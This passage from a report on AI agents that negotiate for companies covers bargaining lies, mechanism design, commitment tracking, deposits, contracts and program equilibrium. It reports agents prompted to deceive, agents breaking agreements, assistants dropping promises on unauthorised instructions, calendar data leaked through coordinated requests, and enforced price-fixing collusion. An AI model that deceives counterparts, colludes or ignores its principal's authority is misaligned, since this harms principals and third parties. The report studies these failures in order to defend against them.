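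The foundry could also mislead the buyer by hiding another customer's order that would make the buyer's castings cheaper to produce, inventing an urgent job to justify a high price, or having a friendly company place an order and cancel it later.

Whether such lies help an agent depends on how the work for different tasks combines. In what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a concave domain, adding a task to a large set never adds more work than adding it to part of that set. They proved that no lie helps an agent in a concave domain if the agents use all-or-nothing deals like the weighted coin. Agents that share database queries are in such a domain. The postmen's domain is not concave in general, and decoys often help a postman even if he doesn't fully know the other's tasks.

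Reporting false weights, as in the rig example, is harder to deter than claiming a phantom letter, because an agent can be asked to hand over a letter but not a preference. Few companies would accept the weighted coin toss if the loser had to do both companies' work.

### What better rules can and cannot repair

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that starts with a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. Its best-known success is the second-price auction. When a buyer uses one to choose a foundry, each foundry submits one sealed bid. The lowest bidder wins, but the buyer pays it the amount of the second-lowest bid.

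Suppose three foundries can make a housing for $40, $46 and $55. If all bid their costs, the first wins and is paid $46, the second-lowest bid. Its own bid determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so it gains nothing by misstating its cost. If it bid $47, it would lose a contract that would have earned it a profit of $6 per housing. Bidding $35 would change the result only if a rival bid between $35 and $40, and then the first foundry would win the contract at a loss.

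The auction makes foundries reveal their costs, but the buyer also cares about its data. A reseller that can make the housing for $44 and expects to earn $5 a housing from selling the cost sheet would accept any price above $39. It bids $39, wins and receives $40. Every bidder has bid its true minimum, but the reseller won only because it planned to sell the data. The auction is therefore useful only among foundries that have already passed a check on confidentiality.

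Honest declaration also depends on competition. When one buyer bargains with one foundry, a rule that makes both honest would have to keep each one's declaration from affecting its own price. Under one such rule, the buyer would pay the foundry's declared cost, and the foundry would receive the buyer's declared value. If the cost is $40 and the value is $60, the buyer pays $40, the foundry receives $60, and a third party has to supply the other $20.

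Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other rule avoids this problem. When a buyer and a seller each have private information and it is uncertain whether trade is worthwhile, no mechanism can make honesty the best policy, leave neither side worse off for taking part, and guarantee every beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. For example, suppose the foundry's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The best possible mechanism misses every deal with a gain of less than $25, which loses about 16% of the total gains from trade.

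Under any protocol, some good deals will fail because each side holds out for better terms, even if both agents reason perfectly.

### Testing the protocols on A2A messages

Albayaydh and Zhao tried to bring these protocols to language-model agents. They wrote bargaining and auction rules as A2A message formats and placed a checking program between the agents. The program sends back any message that breaks a rule, such as an offer that refers to an expired deadline. It flags messages that are legal but odd, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one, and lets them through.

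Agents negotiated the two-issue task under three conditions, with 30 trials per condition for each of two models. The table shows the average share of the maximum total that the agents achieved when they reached a deal.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed message formats | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed formats and checking | 78.2% | 82.8% |

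With the weights above, an even split achieves 75%, so the agents in free conversation gained little from their different priorities. The formats helped the larger model find better trades, and all agents that used them reached a deal. Checking mainly made results more consistent. It nearly halved the spread for the smaller model but did not raise the larger model's average.

Free conversation was also more reliable than it first appeared. The software counted 27 of the smaller model's 30 conversations as agreements. When the researchers read the other three, two had ended in agreements the software missed. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counter-offer.

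Albayaydh and Zhao then ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins an item and pays the second-highest bid. The three bidders valued it at 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the bidder with the highest value won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. They conclude that agents aren't necessarily honest even when a mechanism makes honesty the best policy.

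The warning is fair, but the 3.3% figure measures precision more than deceit. The smaller model's bids ranged from 75 to 100, and any bid above 65 won the item at the same price. A bid of 75 would have hurt the agent only if a rival had bid between 75 and 90.

A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, failed. The agents agreed in one of 24 trials before the researchers ran out of their daily quota of model calls, and the prompts didn't vary between conditions as planned. The other results come from two small models that negotiated only with copies of themselves, so they are a poor guide to how well current frontier models would bargain.

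The checking program checks that an offer has the right format and arrives on time, but a buyer's agent that declared weights of 1 and 1.5 would pass every check. A better model would not remove this limit.

### Agents that accept too quickly

An agent can follow a protocol correctly and still get a poor deal for its principal. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, studied a four-player conquest game in which players can make private, non-binding agreements. They compared people with agents built on six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families.

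The agents accepted the first proposal without a counter-offer in 67.6% of the deals they closed, compared with 56.3% for people. That gap could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so in 79.8% of its deals. The agents also promised to send troops to help an opponent about six times as often per deal as people did.

Telling agents to propose deals that favoured themselves raised their win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. A foundry that wants better terms therefore has an incentive to write such instructions. The agents kept about 70% of their agreements and people kept about 65%. Both rates are too low for a buyer with 40 to lose unless something enforces the deal.

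### Negotiating over norms

So far the agents have bargained within fixed rules of conduct. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe norms as shaping the set of valid agreements, and negotiation as choosing one from that set. The buyer's thirty-day deletion rule conflicts with the foundry's rule that it must keep files on large quotes for a year, so no valid agreement exists. At least one of these norms has to change before the agents can agree on anything else.

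The agents can treat the norm as another issue and trade it against the price. This works only for norms that the principal is free to change and has authorised its agent to change. If tax law requires the foundry to keep a document, its agent can't offer the buyer an earlier deletion date in exchange for a higher price.

The agents can also use argumentation, in which they exchange reasons as well as offers. Formal versions record which arguments attack which others, and a program accepts an argument if it can be defended against every attack. Suppose the foundry's agent says the foundry keeps files in case a quote is disputed, and the buyer's agent says the buyer fears leaks. The buyer's agent can then argue that the foundry doesn't need a readable copy. The foundry could keep an encrypted file, and an outside firm could hold the key and release it only in a dispute. That would address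 both concerns, which a compromise of 180 days would not.

Stating a reason commits the foundry to a claim the buyer can test, even if the claim is false. If the foundry's agent rejects the encrypted file without giving another reason, the buyer should suspect that the foundry wanted to keep the data for something other than disputes.

An argument can also change what an agent wants. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that goals stay fixed during a negotiation, but they cite Katia Sycara's work on how agents can influence one another's goals. Such influence is partly a risk for an agent with a principal, because a persuasive counterpart could talk the agent out of a rule that its principal needs.

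Software can also derive norms from values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite proposals for selecting the set of norms that best fits a ranked list of values. Two agents could use such a method to draft rules for their joint task, but if their rankings differ, they would first have to negotiate a shared one.

### Training models to resolve value conflicts

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, tested whether practice makes a model better at such conversations. They generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that follows protocol strictly and one that improvises. Two copies of Qwen3-14B played opposing personas for up to seven rounds. Another model judged whether the copies had agreed on a concrete plan and scored the result from 0 to 5 on how far it expanded everyone's knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Conversations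 without an agreement scored 0. The researchers used the scores to train one copy.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A separate judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 57% to 63% of its consistent comparisons, depending on how the models generated text. A model trained towards the same objective without negotiating did worse than the original at resolving conflicts.

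In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model's solution is to guide the client towards coming forward voluntarily. That satisfies both personas if the client agrees, but the conflict remains if the client refuses.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. The scoring makes this a real danger for a purchasing agent. Failing to agree always scored 0 and no agreement could score less, so the model could never score higher by refusing a deal. The buyer's agent often does better by refusing, since a deal with a reseller is worth −40 to it and walking away is worth 0. The prompts also told both agents to consider the other's aims, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one agent tries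 to exploit the other.

### Merging values instead of trading

In every case so far, the agents keep their own values and settle on terms. Some writers have proposed that very capable AIs could instead combine their values. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to corporations that can either trade or merge. Trade involves continual bargaining and enforcement. To merge, the two AIs would build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer everything they own to it.

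LessWrong's *Values handshakes* uses the term "values handshake" for a merger between superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than people. It quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they replace themselves with a single AI that pursues both goals in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI can use each resource for whichever product that resource suits better, and no third party can play one side against the other.

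Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 do not necessarily produce a 60–40 mix of products. Suppose that any tonne of matter can make as many paperclips as thumbtacks. A merged AI that gives each paperclip a weight of 0.6 and each thumbtack 0.4 will make only paperclips, since a tonne of paperclips is worth more to it. The thumbtack AI gave up a 40% chance of victory and gets nothing. The same thing happens in the rig example if the buyer's weight rises above two thirds, because the merged agent then gives the buyer every hour in both places. To get a 60–40 mix, the AIs could use equal weights, which would make all divisions equally good, and add a tie-breaking rule that sets the split.

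Weights are also meaningful only if the AIs measure their utilities in the same units. *Gains from trade* proposes that agents fix a common scale and then add their utilities. But counting one AI's utilities at ten times their size has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten, so choosing the scale becomes another negotiation over who gets what.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that maximising a fixed weighted combination of utilities is inappropriate when the parties hold different beliefs. Suppose the buyer is fairly sure that demand for pumps will rise and the foundry is fairly sure that it will fall. Both would prefer an arrangement that gives the buyer's aims more weight if demand rises and the foundry's more weight if it falls, because each expects to come out ahead. The paper replaces the fixed weights with ones that shift over time towards whichever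 party predicted better.

In a values handshake, each side's values are weighted by its power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* accepts that such bargains give more to the powerful, regardless of what people think is fair. This gives an AI an incentive to build up its strength before it meets the other, or to exaggerate it. Alexander's example rules out exaggeration by assuming that both sides know the odds. If they don't, misdeclaring is advantageous, as it was with the test rig.

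Critics also doubt that advanced AIs will have utility functions they can extract and average. A language model's values, as far as it has any, are spread through its network, and nobody knows how to separate them from the rest. Dai's proposal only requires the AIs to verify the new AI while they build it, which Dai thought would be much easier than inspecting each other's existing code. If the AIs rewrote themselves instead, they might need a trusted third party to check the result, and there would be no third party once only two AIs were left.

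*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* considers what would follow if mergers did work. Merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would need such laws, and that the same laws would protect people's property. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

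A purchasing agent faces a simpler obstacle: it has no right to merge its values with another agent's. The buyer's agent acts for the pump manufacturer, which would object if its agent gave 40% of its weight to the foundry's profits. At most, the two agents could reasonably agree on a shared objective for one project, such as finding the cheapest housing that passes the pressure test, with a fixed division of the savings.

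## Contracts and institutions that enforce agreed terms

Suppose the buyer's agent and the foundry's agent have agreed on a price, a sixty-day limit on storing the cost data and a ban on reselling it. The foundry's agent can still choose not to comply. An outsider, such as a court, a marketplace or a company that holds a deposit, can prevent a breach or deter it with penalties, but it has to know what each side owes at any given moment.

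### The life of a commitment

One of the foundry's commitments is to send a redesign within a week if the cost data arrives by Friday. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) shows how each agent can work out the state of such a commitment from the messages it has sent and received.

| State | How the redesign commitment gets there |
|---|---|
| Created | The foundry's agent makes the offer |
| Detached | The data arrives by Friday, so the foundry now owes the redesign |
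| Expired | Friday passes without the data, so the foundry owes nothing |
| Discharged | The redesign arrives within a week |
| Violated | The week passes without a redesign |
| Cancelled | The foundry withdraws its promise |
| Released | The buyer lets the foundry off |

King and colleagues cover every state here except cancelled and released. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) includes both among the basic operations on a commitment, which the debtor can cancel and the creditor can release. If the buyer releases the foundry, nobody has broken a promise, but if the foundry cancels after receiving the data, it has broken one and may owe compensation.

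The two sides can disagree about a commitment's state even if both are honest. King and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays through an escrow service, which holds the money for the merchant. The customer knows that the payment has started the shipping deadline, but the merchant has received no message about the payment. Their software finds such gaps and adds the missing messages to the protocol, in this case a notice from the customer to the merchant. The foundry would need a similar notice if it hired a design office that sent the redesign straight to the buyer. Otherwise, only the buyer would know that the redesign was late.

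Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) apply commitments to language-model agents in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. An agent that delegates work must check evidence of completion before it marks the commitment as discharged, and it still owes its own creditor the result. If the foundry's subcontractor fails, the foundry's agent has to find another one. The method raised task scores by up to 18.7 points over other coordination methods. But the agents shared a goal, so none had a reason to fake the evidence.

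### Who may release a promise

An agent can also lose track of a commitment or let the wrong person cancel it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models as assistants in a workplace chat. In a typical episode, the assistant has promised Alice that it will book a room once an agenda is final, and someone then tells it not to bother. Only Alice, someone she has named or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise, so Alice's manager can't by default.

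The researchers ran 1,080 test episodes on each model, half of them without any policy about who may cancel. The table shows the results from that half.

| Model | Kept the promise after Alice cancelled it | Dropped it on a peer's or bot's word, without asking Alice | Dropped it although nobody had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 61% | 64% |
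| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

Small models often acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few messages later. Larger models kept track of the cancellation but too readily accepted one from anybody. GPT-6.1 Sol usually checked with Alice when a peer hinted that the room was unnecessary, but it dropped its promise to book the room in 83% of runs when a peer told it directly not to book. Some of the dropped promises in the last column come from a flaw in the test, which left out text the assistant needed in one type of request.

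When Alice cancelled and a peer then said to go ahead after all, every model except GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the peer at least 67% of the time.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's overall accuracy from 50% to 81%, but did little for small models that lost track of cancellations. The researchers then gave the other five models a ledger for recording each promise and its status. Four of them almost entirely stopped carrying out cancelled promises. Without the policy, though, all five often recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 49% with the policy alone and 83% with both the policy and the ledger.

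These were scripted conversations among colleagues, but the same problem could arise at the foundry. If a salesperson tells the foundry's agent, "The buyer says we can keep the file for a year," the agent should check with the buyer. When Wei and colleagues tested second-hand reports like this without a policy, four of the six models checked with the creditor at most 10% of the time.

### Institutions that block or punish

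A marketplace can keep such records itself instead of relying on each agent's memory. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes electronic institutions as setting "the rules of the game in agent societies", which cover what agents may and may not do, and in what circumstances.

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built AMELI, software that runs such an institution. All messages between agents go through AMELI, which filters out any that the rules don't allow at that point. The institution's designer divides its activities into scenes, each with its own roles and permitted messages. In their example of a commodity market, traders first enter a meeting room, where a manager matches them by what they want to trade. They then move to a trading room as buyers or sellers.

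A permitted message can also create an obligation. AMELI records which agent has the obligation, what message it must send and in which scene. It could therefore check whether the foundry had sent its redesign, but it could not record a duty to keep a file secret in the same way, because no message fulfils that duty.

Regimentation means blocking forbidden acts. *Governing Governance* (2017) compares it to a station barrier that stops anyone without a ticket from reaching the platform. The alternative, enforcement, lets the agent break the rule but adds a second rule that punishes the violation, such as a fine for travelling without a ticket. Regimentation works only where someone can build the barrier, and it leaves no room for emergencies. For example, a driver may have a good reason to speed on the way to a hospital.

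A marketplace could block the foundry's agent from requesting cost data until the foundry had signed the contract. It couldn't stop an employee from copying the file later, so the buyer has to rely mainly on punishment to deter resale.

### Paying to withdraw

Some breaches are worth allowing. Suppose the contract to make the pump housings is worth 10 to the buyer and 10 to the foundry, and each gets 0 without it. Another customer has a one-in-five chance of offering the foundry a job worth 40, but the foundry has capacity for only one job. If the contract is fully binding, the foundry has to turn down the better job.

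The agents could write an exception for this case. A contract whose terms depend on future events is called a contingency contract. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three reasons why such contracts often fail. Companies don't foresee every event that matters, there are too many combinations of events to list, and sometimes only one side can observe an event and can therefore lie about it.

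Their alternative is a leveled commitment contract, in which either side may withdraw for any reason if it pays the other a penalty fixed in advance. With a penalty of 15, the foundry would take the better job and earn 40 − 15 = 25, while the buyer would receive 15 instead of 10. On average, the foundry earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13 and the buyer earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11, both more than under the binding contract.

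Strategic behavior can reduce this benefit. If the buyer might also want to withdraw, the foundry may gain by waiting. If the buyer withdraws first, the foundry collects the penalty and takes the other job, for a total of 55. If the buyer doesn't withdraw, the foundry gets the original 10. With a probability *q* that the buyer withdraws, the expected payoff from waiting is 10 + 45*q*, which exceeds the 25 from withdrawing when *q* is above one third. If both sides wait, they may keep a contract that both want to leave. Sandholm and Lesser nevertheless show that leveled commitment can raise both sides' expected payoffs and make some deals possible when no fully binding contract would suit both sides.

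The penalty determines how firm the commitment is, so the agents may want to bargain over it. In Bo An and Victor Lesser's (2011) model, agents negotiate the penalty together with the price.

An agent that withdraws from a contract has to say so, which makes the penalty easy to collect. But a foundry that resells cost data will try to hide the sale, so any penalty for resale has to allow for the chance that nobody finds out.

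### A deposit that resellers won't pay

Suppose the buyer requires each foundry to place a deposit with an independent company, which pays it out if it finds that the foundry resold the data. A reseller would gain 30 from the sale, and the company would catch it 60% of the time. With a deposit of *D*, the reseller's expected profit is

30 − 0.6*D*,

which is negative when *D* is above 50. In general, the deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection.

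Investigators also make mistakes. If they blame 5% of honest foundries, a deposit of 50 costs an honest foundry 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average. The foundry will still post the deposit if it expects to earn more than 2.5 from the pump contract.

The deposit therefore separates the two types of foundry, which the free promise of confidentiality could not do. At a deposit of just over 50, an honest foundry expects to lose 2.5 and a reseller that sells the data expects to lose slightly more than 30. A reseller that wants only the data won't post the deposit. Once a foundry has posted it, the buyer's belief that the foundry is safe rises from 0.7 to 1.

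If honest foundries add the 2.5 to their price, the buyer gains 7.5 from each of them instead of 10. Since they make up 70% of suppliers, the buyer averages 5.25 per supplier. That is better than the 4.25 it averaged with the behavioural test, a figure that doesn't include the cost of the test.

A reseller that also wants the casting work is harder to deter. It may post the deposit to get the contract and then decide whether to sell the data as well. Selling raises its risk of losing the deposit from 5% to 60%, so the deposit has to exceed 30 / 0.55, or about 54.5. Above that amount, the reseller keeps the data confidential, and the buyer can work with it safely even though the reseller's values haven't changed.

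The deposit does more to deter resale than to compensate the buyer. If a reseller sold the data anyway, the buyer would lose 40 and recover only 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, even if it received the whole deposit. Paying the deposit to the buyer would also give the buyer a reason to make false accusations, so someone other than the buyer should judge them.

Everything depends on how well the investigators can tell honest foundries from resellers. The table keeps the rate of wrongful punishment at 5%.

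| Chance of catching a reseller | Deposit must exceed | Average cost of that deposit to an honest foundry |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 100 | 5 |
| 10% | 300 | 15 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 150 |

If honest foundries expect to earn 8 from the pump contract, they would accept the deposit in the top two rows but not in the others. With a 10% chance of detection, any deposit large enough to deter a reseller also drives away the honest foundries.

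### Comparing mechanisms in CoopEval

A deposit is one of many ways to change what agents gain from cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared several of these methods using the same models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

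The main results come from four games in which self-interest works against the group: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers compete on price. The agents played under these arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again and remember recent rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners but see how each new partner behaved before. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
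- **Mediation.** Each agent may let a third party choose its action. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do.
- **Contracting.** Agents agree to payments between them that depend on how they act.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, if one agent delegates, the other earns 3 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting itself. If one agent doesn't delegate, the other loses nothing by delegating, since the mediator will defect for it.

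A contract can produce the same result by making a defector pay a cooperator 3. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 5 − 3 = 2 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 3 = 3 and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is better in both cases, and when both agents cooperate, neither pays.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four kinds of mechanism can support that outcome in an equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats a player would be unwilling to carry out. For repetition and reputation, the game must be likely enough to continue, and reputation also needs the fuller histories. The simpler version of reputation supports the outcome only in an ordinary equilibrium, which may rely on such threats. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the mechanisms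 make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

In practice, the mechanisms differed widely. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score under selection pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller histories | 0.227 | not calculated |
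| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the models that used the mechanism badly disappeared, and nearly all the remaining models cooperated.

For mediation and contracting, each agent proposed a design and voted on the proposals. One good proposal was often enough, and agents usually accepted the winning contract. Reputation may have done worse because agents had to interpret long histories on their own. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

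A contract can raise the total payoff while leaving one agent worse off than the others. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, because other agents paid it. Claude averaged 0.557, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". The buyer could end up with an enforceable contract that mostly benefits the foundry.

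Of the four games, the trust game most resembles the buyer's problem. One player decides whether to entrust more money to another, who decides whether to share the returns. Most models struggled to write a good contract for this game, and repetition worked slightly better than mediation or contracting.

Tewolde cautions that these scores rank particular implementations and that other designs could change the order. Reputation, for example, might work better if agents could first agree on how to judge one another's histories. The researchers also ran each combination of models only three times, so results for a single model in a single game are uncertain. The most important limit for the buyer is that the software tracked every action and enforced every payment, which no one can do for resale.

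### What a contract can't see or foresee

The foundry could keep a copy of the cost sheet after the deletion date without anyone outside knowing. A larger penalty makes up for a low chance of detection only up to a point, as the deposit figures show. Improving detection may be better. For example, the buyer could put a slightly different invented figure in each supplier's copy of the cost sheet, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source.

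A contract can also fail because it leaves something out. Chugh and colleagues had one agent stall a group meeting by making excuses for why its principal couldn't attend. The other agents often postponed the meeting past the requested week, because nobody had specified how many people had to attend or who could delay it. A foundry whose contract forbids it to "resell" cost data might still use the data to advise the buyer's competitor for a fee.

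The parties can reduce such gaps by naming someone to interpret the contract, as companies do with arbitrators. The parties then have to trust the arbitrator's judgment as well as the wording.

### Who pays for a breach

An agent has no money of its own, so a penalty must fall on its principal. Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Courts and tribunals have also held companies to what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

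Liability is less clear when an agent exceeds its authority or when the other side manipulates it into a bad deal. A signed delegation chain would help by showing what the principal had authorised. The principal might also blame the model's developer, but the buyer would usually do better to pursue the foundry, because the two have a contract.

Winning a claim doesn't help if the foundry can't pay. Suppose a reseller operates through a company with assets of 20. Even if the contract sets a penalty of 100, the reseller can lose only 20. With a 60% chance of detection, its expected loss is 12, which is less than the 30 it gains from the sale. The buyer should therefore collect a deposit before it sends the data. A small honest foundry may not be able to afford one, but a bank or insurer could guarantee the amount for a fee if it could tell which foundries were honest.

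The law may also limit the deposit, because courts in the United States and other common-law countries can refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the harm. If the chance of detection were 10%, the deposit would have to exceed 300 for a breach that costs the buyer 40. A court might reduce that deposit or order it returned to the foundry.

The foundry may replace the model behind its agent after signing the contract. Its obligations stay the same, because the contract binds the company. But the buyer tested the old model, and the new one may not have a record of promises made in earlier conversations. The contract could require the foundry to announce such changes, transfer its record of open commitments to the new model and let the buyer test again. It could also let the buyer withdraw without penalty if the new model fails.

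### Deals at someone else's expense

Enforcement also makes harmful agreements more reliable. In CoopEval's version of the Traveler's Dilemma, "cooperation" means that two sellers both charge the highest price, $5, instead of competing down to $2. Their average payoff was 2.2 without a mechanism and 4.1 with contracts, on a scale where 2 is full competition and 5 is full cooperation. CoopEval counts this increase as a success, although the sellers' customers would consider it price-fixing.

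Two foundries could similarly agree that whichever undercuts the other on the pump contract pays a penalty. A program holding both foundries' deposits could enforce that agreement, though a court wouldn't. Tewolde and colleagues warn that this kind of cooperation can harm the wider group. Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card" that would list a mechanism's requirements, guarantees, test results and known safety failures.

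Collusion is also hard for its victims to notice. In another experiment by Chugh and colleagues, several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a different weekday. Each request looked harmless, but together the answers revealed the professor's schedule for the week. In every run, the professor's agent disclosed the professor's availability and the names of events on the calendar.

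Their proposed remedy is a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It has five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Identity | Signatures that show who sent a message and for which principal |
| Communication | Reliable delivery in a fixed order, including to groups |
| Personal firewall | Checks on messages against the principal's policies and the sender's authority |
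| Shared norms | Rules about who may speak when and about what, including formal contracts for important tasks |
| Institutions | Investigation after the fact, with penalties |

The contracts in the fourth layer specify which messages may follow which, as an electronic institution does. Developers could analyse a contract in advance to see whether one agent could stall the rest. The firewalls would then detect messages that broke the contract.

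The institutions deal with harm that no single agent can detect. Each agent would keep a signed, tamper-evident record of its conversations. Investigators could compare these records and see, in the case of the professor's calendar, that the separate requests formed a pattern. They could then revoke the offenders' access, and other agents' firewalls would refuse messages from the offenders. A foundry that depends on selling through agents might fear losing access more than losing a deposit.

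Chugh and colleagues have not yet shown that the full design works. Checking every message would slow agents down, and the researchers leave open who would write an institution's rules and decide on penalties. The records would cover only what agents sent through the system, so they wouldn't show a foundry employee selling the cost sheet over the phone.

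## Committing by showing the decision procedure

Deposits, contracts and institutions all need an outsider to hold money, keep records or punish breaches. Two agents can sometimes commit without an outsider if each lets the other read the program that will make its decision. Unlike with cheap talk, the receiver can check the promise, and the sender can break it only by running a different program.

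The two companies whose agents swap sales forecasts face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate by sending accurate forecasts and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Instead of choosing directly, each company could submit a program that reads the other program's source code before it acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner can gain by replacing only its own.

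### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest program that makes cooperation stable cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits this program to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, before Tennenholtz used it. Suppose both companies have submitted this program, and one considers replacing it.

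| The company's program | What the other company's copy-checker does | The company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The copy-checker, unchanged | Cooperates | 3 |
| Any other program that defects | Defects | 1 |
| Any other program that cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| Any other program that chooses at random | Defects | Between 0 and 1 |

No replacement earns more than 1, so both companies keep the copy-checker and earn 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if both had submitted "always defect", neither could gain by changing its program alone.

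The copy-checker is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores. If one company's programmer adds a comment, the two programs are no longer identical, so both defect and each company earns 1. Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space has the same effect. Two companies that write their programs separately would almost never produce the same text.

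Looser text matching creates another problem because programs can exploit it. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. He thinks the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A sturdier program would examine what the other program does and ignore how its owner wrote it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. A company facing FairBot therefore earns at most 1 by defecting and can earn 3 by cooperating in a way that FairBot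 can prove.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and whether the other will depends on what it can prove about the first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question. Around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

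In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If this statement has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
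3. Anyone can see this from the two programs' code, so the proof system can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The prediction fulfils itself, so the outcome depends on which prediction the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues also studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. This is because the same argument works for the statement "both programs defect".

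A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider proofs only up to a certain length. The programs still cooperate if that limit is high enough. Trying every proof in alphabetical order would take far too long, but a program could start with a proof that its owner already knows.

FairBot has two practical drawbacks. It cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will too, so a company whose code would cooperate but is too tangled to verify gets the same treatment as a cheat. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid the second drawback. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against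 one that always defects.

### Running the other program

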